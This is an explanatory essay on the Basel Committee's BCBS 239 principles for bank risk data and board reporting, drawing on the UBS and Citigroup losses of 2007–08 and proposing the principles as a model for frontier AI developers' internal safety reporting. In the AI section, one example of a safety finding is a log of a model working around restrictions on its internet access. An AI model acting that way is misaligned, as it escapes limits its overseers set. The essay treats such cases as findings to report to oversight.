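# BCBS 239, the Basel Committee's principles for bank risk reporting, as a model for AI developers

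## Why bank boards did not see their risks in 2007 and 2008

BCBS 239 is the common name for a set of principles on how large banks should combine their risk data and report their risks to the people who run and oversee the banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a standing committee of central banks and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, published it in January 2013 as number 239 in its series of publications. Eleven of the fourteen principles apply to banks, and the other three apply to supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, such as the European Central Bank or the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

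The principles are a response to the financial crisis that began in 2007, in which some of the world's largest banks lost tens of billions of dollars on mortgage securities that their directors had thought safe or had not known about. In *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote that among the most significant lessons of the crisis was that banks' computer and data systems could not support the management of financial risk. Many banks could not add up their exposures (the amounts they stood to lose if a borrower or a market failed) quickly and accurately across the whole group. Inquiries into individual banks only partly support this diagnosis, because people at UBS and Citigroup also misjudged positions whose size was in the records.

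### What a board does, and what it depends on

A bank's board of directors has perhaps a dozen members, most of whom do not work at the bank, and meets several times a year. It appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy and sets the bank's risk appetite, which the Committee defines as the level and type of risk a firm is able and willing to assume, given its business objectives and its obligations to stakeholders. A risk appetite usually includes numerical limits, such as a ceiling on the loss the bank would accept in a bad year, and may include plain statements, for instance that the bank wants no large bet on property prices. Senior management, the executives who run the bank day to day, must keep the bank within this risk appetite.

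Directors learn about a bank's risks almost entirely from reports that the executives' own staff prepare, because they cannot count the bonds on a trading floor themselves. Robert Rubin, a former chairman of Citigroup, testified in 2010 to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US government had set up to investigate the causes of the crisis. According to HousingWire, he said that tracking such securities and the risk beneath them took a "level of granularity" that a board would not have.

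Banks try to make up for this with "three lines of defence". Traders, lenders and other business units take the risks and answer for them. Risk managers and compliance officers, who do not report to those units, measure the risks and can object to them. Internal auditors check whether everyone else is doing their job, and report to the board. Directors hear from several groups with different interests, which is a protection as long as the groups do not all make the same mistake.

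The reports are hard to produce because a large bank is a parent company with hundreds of subsidiaries or more. It has so many because countries license banks locally, tax and liability rules reward separate companies, and every takeover brings in others. Many subsidiaries keep their own records, often on software that a predecessor firm chose long ago. Suppose a carmaker borrows from a bank's German subsidiary and trades currency derivatives with its London one, while a trading desk in New York holds the carmaker's bonds. To find its total exposure to the carmaker, the bank must match three entries under three spellings of the carmaker's name, convert them to one currency and one date, and add them. The Committee calls this work risk data aggregation, meaning the defining, gathering and processing of risk data so that a bank can measure its performance against its risk appetite. Where the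 systems do not connect, people do it by hand, often in spreadsheets, which the Committee calls a manual workaround.

### The securities behind the losses

Most of the damage came from assets built on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. Banks pooled thousands of these loans and sold bonds that paid out of the borrowers' monthly payments. They then pooled many of those bonds into collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, and cut each CDO into slices. When borrowers default, the lowest slice takes the loss first, then the one above it. The highest slice, which bankers called super-senior, loses money only after all the slices below it are wiped out.

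Rating agencies gave the super-senior slices their best grade, AAA. Almost everybody considered these slices riskless, so they paid very little interest, few investors wanted them, and the banks that built the CDOs often kept them. The second pooling was the weakness because all the bonds inside a CDO depended on the same American housing market, so a general fall in house prices could quickly wipe out the lower slices together. According to the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS believed their own models and kept the slices that looked safest.

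### UBS

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the country's bank supervisor at the time, investigated the losses at UBS, Switzerland's largest bank. Its report, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), concluded that UBS had not been aware of the extent and nature of its exposure to subprime and related markets until the beginning of August 2007. Until the middle of that year, internal reports to senior management had been consistently optimistic, citing the securities' AAA ratings, how easily they could be sold, and the hedges, which are trades meant to offset a loss. But the investment bank held about $50 billion of super-senior CDOs. UBS wrote down $42.8 billion over 2007 and the first half of 2008, including about $21.7 billion on those CDOs, the largest single source of loss.

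Two features of the reporting explain how $50 billion could go unnoticed. UBS measured its trading risks chiefly by value at risk, an estimate, based on past price movements, of the most a position is likely to lose over a short period. AAA securities had barely moved in price, so the super-senior slices added nothing to the measure, and staff left them out of key internal risk reports. Senior management also saw positions only net of hedges, so hedged holdings did not appear in the overview. Some of these hedges covered losses only up to 2 to 4 percent of the holding's value. On a $1 billion holding, such a hedge would have absorbed the first $20 to $40 million of losses and the bank would have borne the rest, but the holding would not have appeared in the report.

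UBS's senior management did not receive a concise overview of all the bank's subprime positions. After Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house investment unit, lost money on subprime securities, a group risk committee requested an in-depth analysis of whether the investment bank was running similar risks. The results were ready only after the crisis had begun. Some of the information needed for such an analysis, including the year the underlying mortgages were made, was hard to get from the bank's data systems.

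None of the three lines of defence caught the problem. The managers of the fixed-income business saw signs of trouble in US housing but kept adding super-senior slices in the second quarter of 2007. Risk controllers gave the AAA rating too much weight, and the Commission found that pressure from the trading side tended to make their checks quick and limited. Internal auditors repeatedly warned about weak infrastructure in the investment bank but did not warn about subprime securities before the crisis. Even the bank's own research analysts, who were publishing gloomy research on the mortgage market for clients, did not expect AAA securities to suffer losses.

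UBS's board had a conservative risk appetite throughout, but it had also set the investment bank ambitious profit targets. The bank repeatedly refused requests for higher limits on lending that looked risky, and preferred securities that it could, in theory, sell at short notice. Limits based on risk measures did not restrain purchases of super-senior CDOs, because those measures put their risk close to zero. A ceiling on the face value of the CDOs would have restrained purchases, but most business lines had none. The total balance sheet had no hard limits either, because a group risk committee declined in March 2007 to impose them for the time being.

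The UBS case only partly supports the Basel Committee's emphasis on computer systems. The Swiss investigators called the bank's data systems insufficient and faulted them for producing a large volume of information but no early warning. Yet they also found that the investment bank's lagging IT had harmed risk control but had not caused the write-downs. They attributed those to strategy, optimistic stress scenarios and too little scepticism about the bank's own processes. Their evidence is limited because they relied partly on UBS's own inquiry and were judging a bank they had supervised, though they conceded that supervisors had missed the danger too. Still, UBS had reached much the same view of itself. In its April 2008 report to shareholders, quoted by Swissinfo, the bank admitted to a "lack of comprehensive subprime risk assessment" and criticised its own bonuses, which had rewarded gross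 revenue without formally considering its quality.

### Citigroup

Citigroup's board papers listed billions of dollars of subprime exposure under another heading and left it out of the subprime total. On 15 October 2007, the bank told the public that its investment-banking arm had $13 billion of subprime exposure. The same day, risk managers gave the board's audit and risk committee a presentation with the same total. The presentation listed $16 billion of super-senior holdings and $27 billion of "liquidity and par puts" separately. A liquidity put was a promise that Citigroup had attached to some of its CDOs. Investors financed the super-senior slice by buying short-term debt, and if the market for that debt dried up, as it did in 2007, the risk of the slice returned to Citigroup.

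The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) put Citigroup's true subprime exposure at $55 billion and asked Charles Prince, the former chief executive, why the bank had at first disclosed only part of it. Prince replied in writing that people inside and outside the bank had thought a material loss on the undisclosed positions extremely unlikely, and so had seen them as different from the subprime exposures that were already losing money. Citigroup disclosed the other $43 billion on 4 November 2007. It wrote down $17.4 billion on subprime assets for the fourth quarter, as National Mortgage News reported, and still held $29.3 billion of collateralized debt obligations.

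A director would not have learned more by asking for a stress test, which calculates what the bank would lose in bad conditions. Murray Barnes, who had worked in Citigroup's independent risk group, described the bank's tests to the inquiry. One applied every three-month stretch of market history since the late 1990s to the bank's current holdings. Another took the worst three-month move in each risk factor and assumed that they all happened at once. Before September 2007 both would have shown a loss of zero on the super-senior slices, because the data contained no period in which such slices had fallen. In a further test, risk managers used their own judgement to try to model an event with a 3 in 10,000 chance of happening, but they still assumed a price move too small to matter.

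Former Citigroup executives disagreed about whether the board had been properly informed. Foley (2010) reported in *The Independent* on testimony that the directors had not known of the tens of billions in mortgage derivatives on the bank's books. Maheras (2010), a former senior executive of the investment bank, told the same inquiry that the board and top management had received appropriate information and had taken reasonable steps as events unfolded. A few months after the losses, the OCC (2008), Citigroup's supervisor, had reviewed the risk information that went to the board. In its letter to the bank, quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review (2011), the examiner wrote that risk management had "insufficient authority" and that the board "had no effective oversight role". Maheras was defending his own business, so the examiner's view deserves more weight, although the OCC also had an interest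 in blaming the bank.

Prince's testimony suggests that more accurate reports alone might not have alerted boards to their risks. He said that if somebody had told him the bank was putting $40 billion of AAA-rated paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it "would not in any way have excited my attention". HousingWire quoted the remark from a transcript that the inquiry released in 2011. If Prince was right about himself, an accurate total would have changed nothing, because he would have relied on the same AAA rating that had misled everybody below him. His account is convenient for him, but it supports reporting what a position consists of as well as its rating or modelled risk.

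The separate headings also had consequences outside the boardroom. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) charged Citigroup with misleading investors by describing its subprime exposure as about $13 billion. The bank paid a $75 million penalty and, according to NYU Law's summary of the case, neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Merrill Lynch's chief executive, Stanley O'Neal, was "startled" to learn that the firm had $30.4 billion of mortgage-related securities, according to the inquiry's findings as HousingWire reported them.

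### Firms that did better

Cases of failure alone cannot show that better information would have helped, since firms with good information might have lost just as much. The nearest thing to a comparison comes from the Senior Supervisors Group, whose members in 2008 were bank and securities supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2007 the group reviewed eleven of the largest banking and securities firms. In *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), it found that some had chosen to keep super-senior holdings that far exceeded their understanding of the risks. The firms that avoided such problems looked at exposures across the whole firm, shared information between departments more effectively and used several measures of the same risk. Their senior managers also made their own critical judgements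 about what complex securities were worth.

That last finding weakens Prince's defence, since some other executives in the same market did doubt the same ratings. However, the comparison is rough. It covers eleven firms and rests on supervisors' judgements after long discussions with those firms, and the supervisors finished it before the turmoil had ended. The firms that did well also had both good information and sceptical managers, so the review cannot show how much either would have achieved alone.

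### From the crisis to BCBS 239

In October 2009, a year after the worst of the panic, the Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) reported what firms still had to fix. The auditors' institute IIA Netherlands, in a 2009 document of the same title, listed the areas that the supervisors thought most needed work, including board direction, risk appetite, information technology and risk aggregation. The Group's December 2010 report covered both risk appetite and IT infrastructure, and the Basel Committee later took its definition of risk appetite from that report.

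The Committee had meanwhile added general guidance on bank-wide risk information in July 2009 and on corporate governance in October 2010. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation, took the step that led directly to BCBS 239. On 4 November 2011 it recommended that standard setters draw up supervisory expectations for risk data at the largest institutions, so that supervisors, the firms and other users could be confident that internal reports "accurately capture the risks". It also proposed that global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would endanger the world financial system, meet these expectations by the beginning of 2016, when extra capital requirements for them would start to take effect.

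A task force with members from thirteen jurisdictions and a chairman from the Bank of Spain drafted the principles. The Committee published a consultation draft in June 2012 and the final text on 9 January 2013. Banks that the Financial Stability Board had named as global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) in November 2011 or November 2012 had until January 2016 to comply, and most missed that deadline. Banks named later had three years from their designation.

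The principles apply to a banking group as a whole and to its individual banks, to the main internal risk models, and to processes that a bank has outsourced. They do not cover financial accounts or the returns that banks file with supervisors, although the Committee thought banks might benefit from extending them that far. The Committee "strongly suggested" that national supervisors also apply the principles to banks important only to their own country's financial system, three years after those banks are designated as such. It let supervisors decide whether to apply them to smaller banks, in proportion to each bank's size and complexity.

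The Basel Committee could only suggest a timetable, because it has no authority over banks and its standards bind no one until national authorities adopt them through law, regulation or supervisory practice. It therefore relied on national supervisors, who were to open discussions with the banks' senior managers in early 2013, probably ask for self-assessments, and agree dates for closing the gaps. The Committee would track progress and share its findings with the Financial Stability Board at least once a year. It noted that new data systems are expensive and slow to bring benefits, and that banks might let the work slip as memories of the crisis faded.

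### Frontier AI developers and safety findings

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their internal reporting can be compared with the banks'. A safety finding is a test result, an incident or an analysis that bears on whether such a model could cause serious harm. Examples are a test in which a model gives useful help with building a biological weapon, and a log of a model working around the restrictions on its internet access. Several developers publish a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. Different teams produce the findings, often with different tools. The executives who decide whether to release a model, and the directors who oversee them, depend on what those teams write down and pass on to them.

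## How a bank must combine its risk data

The first six principles of BCBS 239 cover the work a bank does before anyone writes a report for the board. Principles 1 and 2, on governance and data architecture, are preconditions for the rest. Principles 3 to 6 name the qualities the combined data should have: accuracy and integrity, completeness, timeliness and adaptability. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote "should" throughout and left most of the methods to the banks. Much of the practical detail therefore comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest euro-area banks, and especially from its *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024). According to the ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2024), the guide complements the Principles but does not replace them.

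### An invented client

An invented example shows the kind of error these principles should prevent. Suppose a construction company deals with four departments of one bank. It has borrowed €400 million. It also owes €250 million on derivatives at current market prices, but the derivatives desk entered the company under another spelling of its name. The bank holds €180 million of the company's bonds and has guaranteed €120 million of its debts to a supplier. The guarantee stays off the balance sheet because the bank pays only if the company does not, and the department that issued it records it in its own register. All four positions count in full towards the bank's €800 million limit for this client, and together they exceed it by €150 million.

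| Position | Amount (€ million) | Where the bank recorded it | Amount in the report (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 400 | Loan system, correct name | 400 |
| Derivatives | 250 | Trading system, another spelling | 0 |
| Bonds | 180 | Securities system, correct name | 180 |
| Guarantee | 120 | Separate register, off the balance sheet | 0 |
| Total | 950 | | 580 |

The report shows the client €220 million below the limit, but the client is €150 million above it. A loan officer relying on the report could in good faith lend the company another €200 million, bringing the exposure to €1,150 million.

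### Principle 1: governance

Principle 1 makes the board and senior management responsible for risk data. They must approve how the group combines its data and reports its risks, and give the work enough money and staff. Senior managers must also know what limits the combined figures, such as a subsidiary that sends no data, a step done by hand, or a foreign law that forbids sharing customer records across borders. The board must know about such gaps in the reports it receives. Except where the law prevents it, the Committee expects a bank to combine its data equally well whatever legal structure it has chosen, including its division into subsidiaries.

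The ECB wants one or two of the bank's top executives to take charge of the rules on data, and considers the chief risk officer, alone or with the chief financial officer, a pragmatic choice. Below them are data owners, who are responsible for particular data. Under Principle 2, the Basel Committee divides this responsibility between business and IT departments. The business owner makes sure that client-facing staff enter data correctly, keep them up to date and follow the group's definitions.

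The ECB also wants owners for each key risk indicator and for its critical data elements, the individual fields that the indicator depends on. In the example, the total exposure to the construction company is the indicator, and the client's name and the amount of each position are critical data elements. An owner helps to design the checks on the data, monitors the results and has errors corrected, from the first entry to the finished figure. The owner of the derivatives desk's client data should have noticed the second spelling. Without an owner, the desk can treat names as a matter for IT, IT can point out that the system stores whatever the desk types, and the risk department can add up what it receives.

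Checks on this work follow the three lines of defence. Many data owners work in the business units, which are in the first line. Validators in the second line test whether the process works as intended and suits the bank's risks. They must be independent of the people who run it, and the Committee wants them to have expertise in IT, data and reporting. Internal auditors in the third line review both the data and the validators' work. The Committee keeps validation separate from audit so that the second and third lines remain distinct.

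When governance fails, nobody knows who should correct an error. For the ECB's *Report on the Thematic Review on effective risk data aggregation* (2018), supervisors examined 25 banks and concluded that weaknesses came mainly from unclear responsibility for data quality. Some validation units lacked independence or staff, and some banks had left important subsidiaries out of their plans to apply the Principles. Seven years later the ECB's head of IT, operational risk and resilience, Garcia-Martin (2025), in *RDARR as a Supervisory Priority*, still listed wrongly assigned ownership among the main findings of on-site inspections. (RDARR is the ECB's abbreviation for risk data aggregation and risk reporting.)

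The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) describes a bank that did better. It appointed owners for its data at every stage. Anyone unsure what a figure meant could ask its owner, who also had to fix any faults. A committee under the chief executive checked progress every month. Supervisors reported better data as a result, but they did not name the bank or publish any measurements.

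### Principle 2: data architecture and IT infrastructure

Principle 2 covers what data each system holds, under what names, and how the data pass from one system to the next. The systems must work in a crisis as well as in normal times, so a bank must include risk data in its plans for keeping the business running after a breakdown.

The spelling error in the example breaks Principle 2. The Committee wants a bank to use single identifiers, uniform naming rules or both for its customers, accounts, legal entities and the other parties to its trades. If the bank gives the construction company one code, stores it with every loan, trade, bond and guarantee, and adds up positions by code, the spelling no longer matters. This control alone would raise the reported figure from €580 million to €830 million and reveal that the client was over its limit.

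Some banks in the ECB's 2018 review were working on a group-wide customer key, so that they could find a client's debts even to their small subsidiaries. The ECB also recommended the Legal Entity Identifier, a global code for parties to financial transactions, which authorities and industry were developing when the Principles appeared. Each code identifies only one company, so a bank must also record which companies have the same owner. Otherwise it will miss the combined debt of a borrower that spreads its borrowing over several subsidiaries.

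Identifiers establish who owes the money, but the bank also needs a dictionary that defines each term. If one subsidiary counts exposure before deducting collateral and another counts it afterwards, the sum of their figures has no clear meaning. The Committee calls a dictionary a precondition for accurate data and wants the same definitions used across the group. At Citigroup, a common definition of subprime exposure would have forced somebody to decide openly whether the super-senior holdings and liquidity puts belonged in the total. A bank may still use several data models, as long as it has reliable automatic checks that they agree.

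Supervisors also look for data lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way to the report. The Committee did not use the term in 2013. For the €580 million, lineage would lead from the report to a group database, then to the files that the loan and securities systems sent, and finally to the original entries, showing every conversion and correction in between. With it, a bank can trace an error to its source, judge whether its checks are in the right places and find data for an unusual request. The ECB expects lineage for key risk indicators and their critical data elements down to single attributes, which a database typically stores as columns in a table. In the ECB's consultation, banks asked it to clarify the required level of detail, among other points.

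Lineage traces only data that reached the report, so it can explain the €580 million in the example but would not reveal a guarantee that was never entered in the database.

In 2013, 30 banks assessed themselves and gave themselves lower ratings on Principle 2 than on any other. Compact, a magazine with ties to the consultancy KPMG, reported that the main reasons were missing taxonomies (systematic classifications of data) and poor data ownership. The ECB's 2018 review described banks that used separate systems for separate reports. These banks stored the same data more than once and needed slow, expensive comparisons to make the figures agree. Some could not break a total down to one customer's transactions. According to the Basel Committee, several large banks still lacked a common taxonomy and complete data lineage in 2022.

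### Principle 3: accuracy and integrity

The Committee defines accuracy as how closely a record agrees with the value it should represent. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authority in a way that makes them less reliable. To achieve both, a bank should combine its data largely automatically and protect them with controls as strong as those on its accounts. This is a high standard, since external auditors examine a large bank's accounts every year. The bank should also work towards one authoritative source for each type of risk, which bankers call a "golden source", so that departments do not start from different figures.

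The main check is reconciliation, in which a bank compares its risk data with the systems that supplied them and, where appropriate, with the accounts. It then explains any differences. If the risk database showed €398 million of loans to the construction company and the accounts showed €400 million, an employee would look for the cause, such as a payment that one system recorded a day earlier than the other. The employee would then correct the figure or write down the reason for the difference.

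Comparing totals with the accounts would not catch either error in the example. The €250 million of derivatives is in both the risk data and the accounts, so the totals agree even though one client's name is wrong. Only a client-by-client comparison could reveal the error, and only if the accounts used the correct name. The guarantee is not on the balance sheet, so to find it the bank must compare the risk data with the register in the department that issued it. The Committee's instruction to reconcile with the bank's sources therefore covers more than its accounts.

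Principle 3 allows manual workarounds. The Committee accepts human intervention where a task needs professional judgement, but prefers automation for many other tasks because people make mistakes when they copy and retype data. For each workaround, a bank must explain why it is appropriate, how much the accuracy of the result depends on it, and how the bank will reduce its effect. The ECB adds that a second person should check changes and that the bank should record every change and approval. These controls should remain until the bank has moved every step that materially affects data quality into a controlled IT system.

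Suppose an employee in the example knows both spellings of the client's name and merges the two entries in a spreadsheet every month. The report will include the derivatives as long as the employee remembers to do this. If somebody else prepares the report one month, the exposure will appear to fall by €250 million although the client has repaid nothing. If the bank has documented the workaround, a replacement can repeat it, and a manager can see that the trading system needs correcting.

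In 2018 the ECB found poorly documented, untraceable changes to banks' data. Some banks had no reconciliation procedures, and others had set arbitrary tolerances, the margins of error below which a check does not raise an alarm. A bank that tolerates errors in 1 percent of its records, for instance, may overlook a mistake in its largest loan. Supervisors also saw large-scale miscalculations of key risk ratios and limits, which they blamed on reconciliation errors, extensive manual adjustments, incomplete or inconsistent data and weak controls.

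Garcia-Martin still reported recurring manual corrections in 2025. If staff correct the same figure every month, they are probably fixing the report but not the source. The ECB therefore expects banks to keep a register of the cause and severity of each data problem and the deadline for fixing it. Until a bank has fixed a problem that could hide risk, it should add a margin for caution when it estimates how much capital it needs.

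### Principle 4: completeness

The missing guarantee breaches Principle 4, which requires a bank to capture all material risk data across the group, including off-balance-sheet positions. The spelling error also leaves the client's total incomplete. An identifier fixes that error by linking records the risk system already holds, but it can't supply records from a register that sends the system no data.

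To find such a gap, a bank needs a list of what its data should cover. In 2018 the ECB described a good practice in which banks draw up a yearly inventory of risks across business units, subsidiaries and off-balance-sheet entities. A bank can compare this inventory with the data it has received. In the example, the comparison would show that the guarantee department had sent nothing. The bank would then connect the register to the group's risk system, and with the identifier in place the report would show the full €950 million.

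Under Principle 4, a bank's risk data should also be available by business line, legal entity, type of asset, industry, region and any other grouping that matters for the risk. Totals for each client would not show, for example, that the bank has lent to forty construction companies in the same region. Banks must measure how complete their data are, and identify and explain any exceptions.

The ECB's reviewers found that some banks had unclear reasons for excluding certain subsidiaries or assets from a risk category. Some had not yet brought data from foreign subsidiaries into a central store. Weaknesses often appeared during large IT projects, especially when they overran and staff had to keep combining some data by hand. At the banks with better practice, the board approved every exception, so directors knew what was missing.

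### Principle 5: timeliness

Principle 5 requires a bank to produce combined, up-to-date figures at a speed that depends on how fast the risk can change and how much it matters to the bank. The Committee sets no number of days, but it expects figures on all critical risks to be available rapidly in a crisis. Its examples of critical risks include the combined credit exposure to a large corporate borrower, trading positions, the bank's cash flows and funding, and signs of unauthorised access to its systems. If newspapers reported that the construction company was close to bankruptcy, the bank would need the €950 million figure at once.

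The ECB considers that, under normal conditions, a bank cannot react in time if a monthly or quarterly report takes more than 20 working days to produce. Supervisors had seen many monthly risk reports that took 40 working days or longer. If a trader takes a position on the first day of a month, a monthly report includes it in the month-end figures, about four weeks later. If the report takes 40 working days to prepare, it arrives eight weeks after that, when the position has been on the books for almost three months. At 20 working days the delay is still about two months, so for fast-moving risks a bank needs more frequent reports as well as quicker ones.

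In its 2018 review, the ECB tested banks with a fire drill, a request for risk data at short notice. Each bank had to supply selected figures on liquidity, its ability to meet payments as they fall due. Some banks could not deliver group figures on time, and some subsidiaries missed the deadline. A few banks needed around 60 days after the reporting date to produce certain risk reports, and around 30 days even in stress tests. The more advanced banks had already chosen a set of measures that they would produce weekly or daily in a crisis instead of monthly.

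### Principle 6: adaptability

Under Principle 6, a bank must be able to answer requests from its managers and supervisors that its regular reports don't cover, for example by adding up its exposures to a given list of countries on a given date. UBS lacked this ability in 2007, when its staff struggled to find out what year the mortgages behind its securities had been made. A bank must also be able to adjust when its business, its surroundings or the regulations change.

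Adaptability depends mostly on how much detail the bank keeps. A parent company that receives only the total of a subsidiary's loans cannot break it down by country or industry, but it can group the loans however it needs if the subsidiary sends every transaction with the client's code, country and industry. One bank in the Basel Committee's 2023 report had mainly collected totals at group level, and recognised only during recent crises that it needed readily available figures for individual clients and trading partners. Other banks had begun to take individual transactions directly from their subsidiaries' systems, which also sped up the work considerably.

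In 2018 the ECB found banks relying too heavily on information that computer systems could not easily search, including printed sheets, scanned documents and notes in spreadsheets. Employees of such a bank answer an urgent question by phoning subsidiaries and retyping what they find, which leaves little time for the checks that Principle 3 requires.

### The general clauses

The Committee expects a bank to meet all the principles at the same time, so a quick report must normally also be accurate and complete. Paragraph 22 allows trade-offs only in exceptional circumstances, such as urgent requests about new or unknown risks. Suppose a government stops paying its debts and a bank's directors want to know by evening how much the government owes the bank. An answer that covers most subsidiaries may be more useful that evening than a full one a week later. The bank may give the partial answer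 if the directors know what is missing and the gap does not materially affect risk decisions. The bank also needs written rules for such cases and must be able to explain how the trade-off affected its decisions. It is hard to judge that evening whether the gap is material, because nobody yet knows what the missing subsidiaries hold, so the bank has to estimate the gap and check the estimate afterwards.

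Paragraph 23 sets the test of materiality. A bank may leave information out only exceptionally, and only if the omission does not affect its decisions. The published sentence is easy to misread because its explanatory bracket describes the opposite case, in which the missing information would have influenced the decision-makers or changed their judgement. Banks must include such information. Besides size, banks must also consider the type of risk, the changing nature of their business and how the omission could affect later decisions. They must be able to explain each omission to supervisors.

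Size is a poor guide to whether an item is material. The guarantee in the example is material because it could change the bank's decision. Once the bank has corrected the spelling, the client's exposure is €830 million without the guarantee and €950 million with it. Although both figures exceed the limit, a bank that is €30 million over may decide to wait for the next repayment, while a bank that is €150 million over may stop lending or sell its bonds.

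One weakness of the test is that it depends on what the decision-makers would have done. Citigroup's former chief executive testified that $40 billion of AAA-rated paper would not have caught his attention. Read literally, paragraph 23 would let a bank omit a holding because its leaders were complacent about it. The instruction to consider future effects and the type of risk closes part of this gap, and the rest depends on supervisors questioning what banks leave out.

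Paragraph 25 lets experts fill gaps in the data, but only occasionally. If a subsidiary's system fails at the end of the month, a risk manager may estimate its loans from the previous month's figure and known repayments. The bank must document the estimate clearly enough for an independent person to review the method and criteria. It may not rely on estimates so heavily that they materially affect its compliance with the Principles. A subsidiary whose figures are estimated every month therefore has a data problem to fix.

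Under paragraph 19 of BCBS 239, a bank that outsources the calculation of its exposures is still responsible for the result. It should agree service standards with the supplier, just as it does with its own departments. The Committee foresaw that some outsourcing contracts would run beyond the January 2016 deadline, and said supervisors might need to be flexible in such cases.

Paragraph 29(b) requires a bank to consider risk data whenever it launches a product, changes its IT or buys or sells a business. Before a material acquisition, it must examine how well the other firm combines and reports its risk data and how the purchase would affect its own reporting. The board must explicitly consider the effect on risk data before it decides, and the bank must set a timetable for bringing the new business into its own system. Otherwise, the bank may end up with an additional set of client names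 and definitions.

Paragraph 42 allows a bank to use different measures for different risks, such as the amount owed for loans and value at risk for trading positions, provided that each system makes clear how it reached its figure so that directors can judge the result. The €950 million total in the example makes sense only because the bank's limit counts all four positions in full. Another bank might count a guarantee at half its value and arrive at €890 million without any error in its data. The choice of measure can matter a great deal, as it did when UBS relied on value at risk.

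## What a risk report to the board must contain

Once a bank knows that it could lose €950 million on the construction company, it still has to explain this to directors who may never have heard of the client. The Basel Committee treated calculating risks and reporting them as separate tasks because good data alone do not guarantee that a board receives what it needs to make decisions. Principles 7 to 11 cover the accuracy, scope, clarity, frequency and distribution of the reports.

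### Two versions of one entry

Suppose the bank has corrected both errors and is reporting its position on 31 March. A poor entry in the board's report might read:

> Corporate credit risk remains well managed and broadly in line with appetite. Construction utilisation was somewhat high in the period, reflecting work to correct counterparty data. Total exposure to the largest name is €950.37 million, including off-balance-sheet items. Stress impacts are contained. Management continues to monitor the position closely. Annex 14 has further detail.

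The exposure is correct, but a director could not learn from this entry that the client is over its limit. An entry in line with the Principles might read:

> The board needs to decide how to respond to a construction client that is over its limit. On 31 March the bank's exposure to the client was €950 million, against a limit of €800 million. The previous report wrongly showed €580 million because it omitted a €120 million guarantee and €250 million of derivatives, which the trading system held under another spelling of the client's name. The client has not borrowed more. The risk department is checking all other large clients for the same errors and will report by 15 May. If interest rates fell by one percentage point, the derivatives would raise the exposure to about €1,030 million. Over the past five years such estimates were usually within €25 million of the result. The chief risk officer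 recommends that the bank stop new lending to the client and sell its €180 million of bonds by 30 June, at an expected loss of €6 million. This would reduce the exposure to €770 million. The client is due to repay €50 million of loans on 30 September. In January the board decided to cut lending to construction companies by €500 million this year. The bank has cut €40 million so far, about a third of its first-quarter target.

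### Principle 7: accuracy

Under Principle 7, a report must match the bank's risk data, and the bank must check that it does. At a minimum, paragraph 53 requires a defined process for comparing reports with the data behind them, an inventory of the validation rules the bank applies to the figures, and a procedure for reporting and explaining errors.

A validation rule is a test that a figure must pass. One rule might be that a client's positions add up to the client's total. Another might be that somebody must explain any change of more than a quarter in a client's total within a month, such as the 64 percent rise from €580 million to €950 million. The inventory must also explain how the bank writes down the mathematical or logical relationships it tests, which helps an auditor or a new employee understand the rules.

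These rules would not have caught the original mistake, because the reported €580 million matched the risk database and the loans and bonds in the report added up correctly. Principle 7 protects the board from errors made in producing the report from the database, but the bank depends on its data controls to catch errors already in the database.

When staff find errors, they record them in exceptions reports. In the better entry, the explanation of the old figure serves as one. Without it, directors would probably conclude that the client had borrowed another €370 million in a month, and ask who had approved the loans. They would also have no reason to suspect that other clients' totals were wrong in the same way.

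The extra digits in the poor entry's €950.37 million do not help anyone decide. The Committee distinguishes accuracy from precision, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. A bank that reported €580.00 million every month would be precise, but inaccurate if the true figure were different. Senior managers must decide how accurate and precise regular and crisis reports need to be, based on the decisions that depend on them. An error, like an omission, may be material if it could influence a decision.

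Some figures in a risk report can only be estimates, such as the results of models, scenarios and stress tests. Paragraph 54 of BCBS 239 requires banks to set expectations for the reliability of these estimates so that managers can rely on them with confidence, but it does not expressly require the report to include a margin of error. The Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), a draft that merges its older guidance, adds that reports should highlight weaknesses in risk estimates and any significant assumptions behind them. Citigroup's directors would have learned from such a note in 2007 that the data behind the bank's stress tests contained no fall in the value of super-senior slices.

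### Principle 8: comprehensiveness

Principle 8 requires reports to cover all significant risks, because an accurate report can still omit an entire kind of risk. These risks include credit risk (borrowers do not pay), market risk (prices move against the bank), liquidity risk (the bank runs short of cash) and operational risk (systems fail, or people make mistakes or commit fraud). For credit risk, a report should cover exposure to single clients, countries and industries.

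Paragraph 59 adds items that belong in any report on the whole bank, including its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), forecasts of its capital and liquidity ratios, stress test results, and its plans for raising funds. The report should also show concentrations within and between types of risk. The construction company is a concentration within credit risk, because the bank's loans, derivatives, bonds and guarantee would all lose money if this one client failed.

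Most of the difference between the two entries comes from paragraph 58, which requires reports to present information in the context of limits and risk appetite, recommend action where appropriate, and give the current status of measures agreed by the board or senior management. The poor entry gives the exposure without the limit, so a director would have to remember that the limit is €800 million to notice the breach, and it recommends no action. The better entry proposes a sale, with a date and a cost that the directors can approve or reject. Its last paragraph shows that the bank is behind schedule in carrying out a decision from January. A board that meets several times a year can easily lose track of such decisions unless somebody reports on them.

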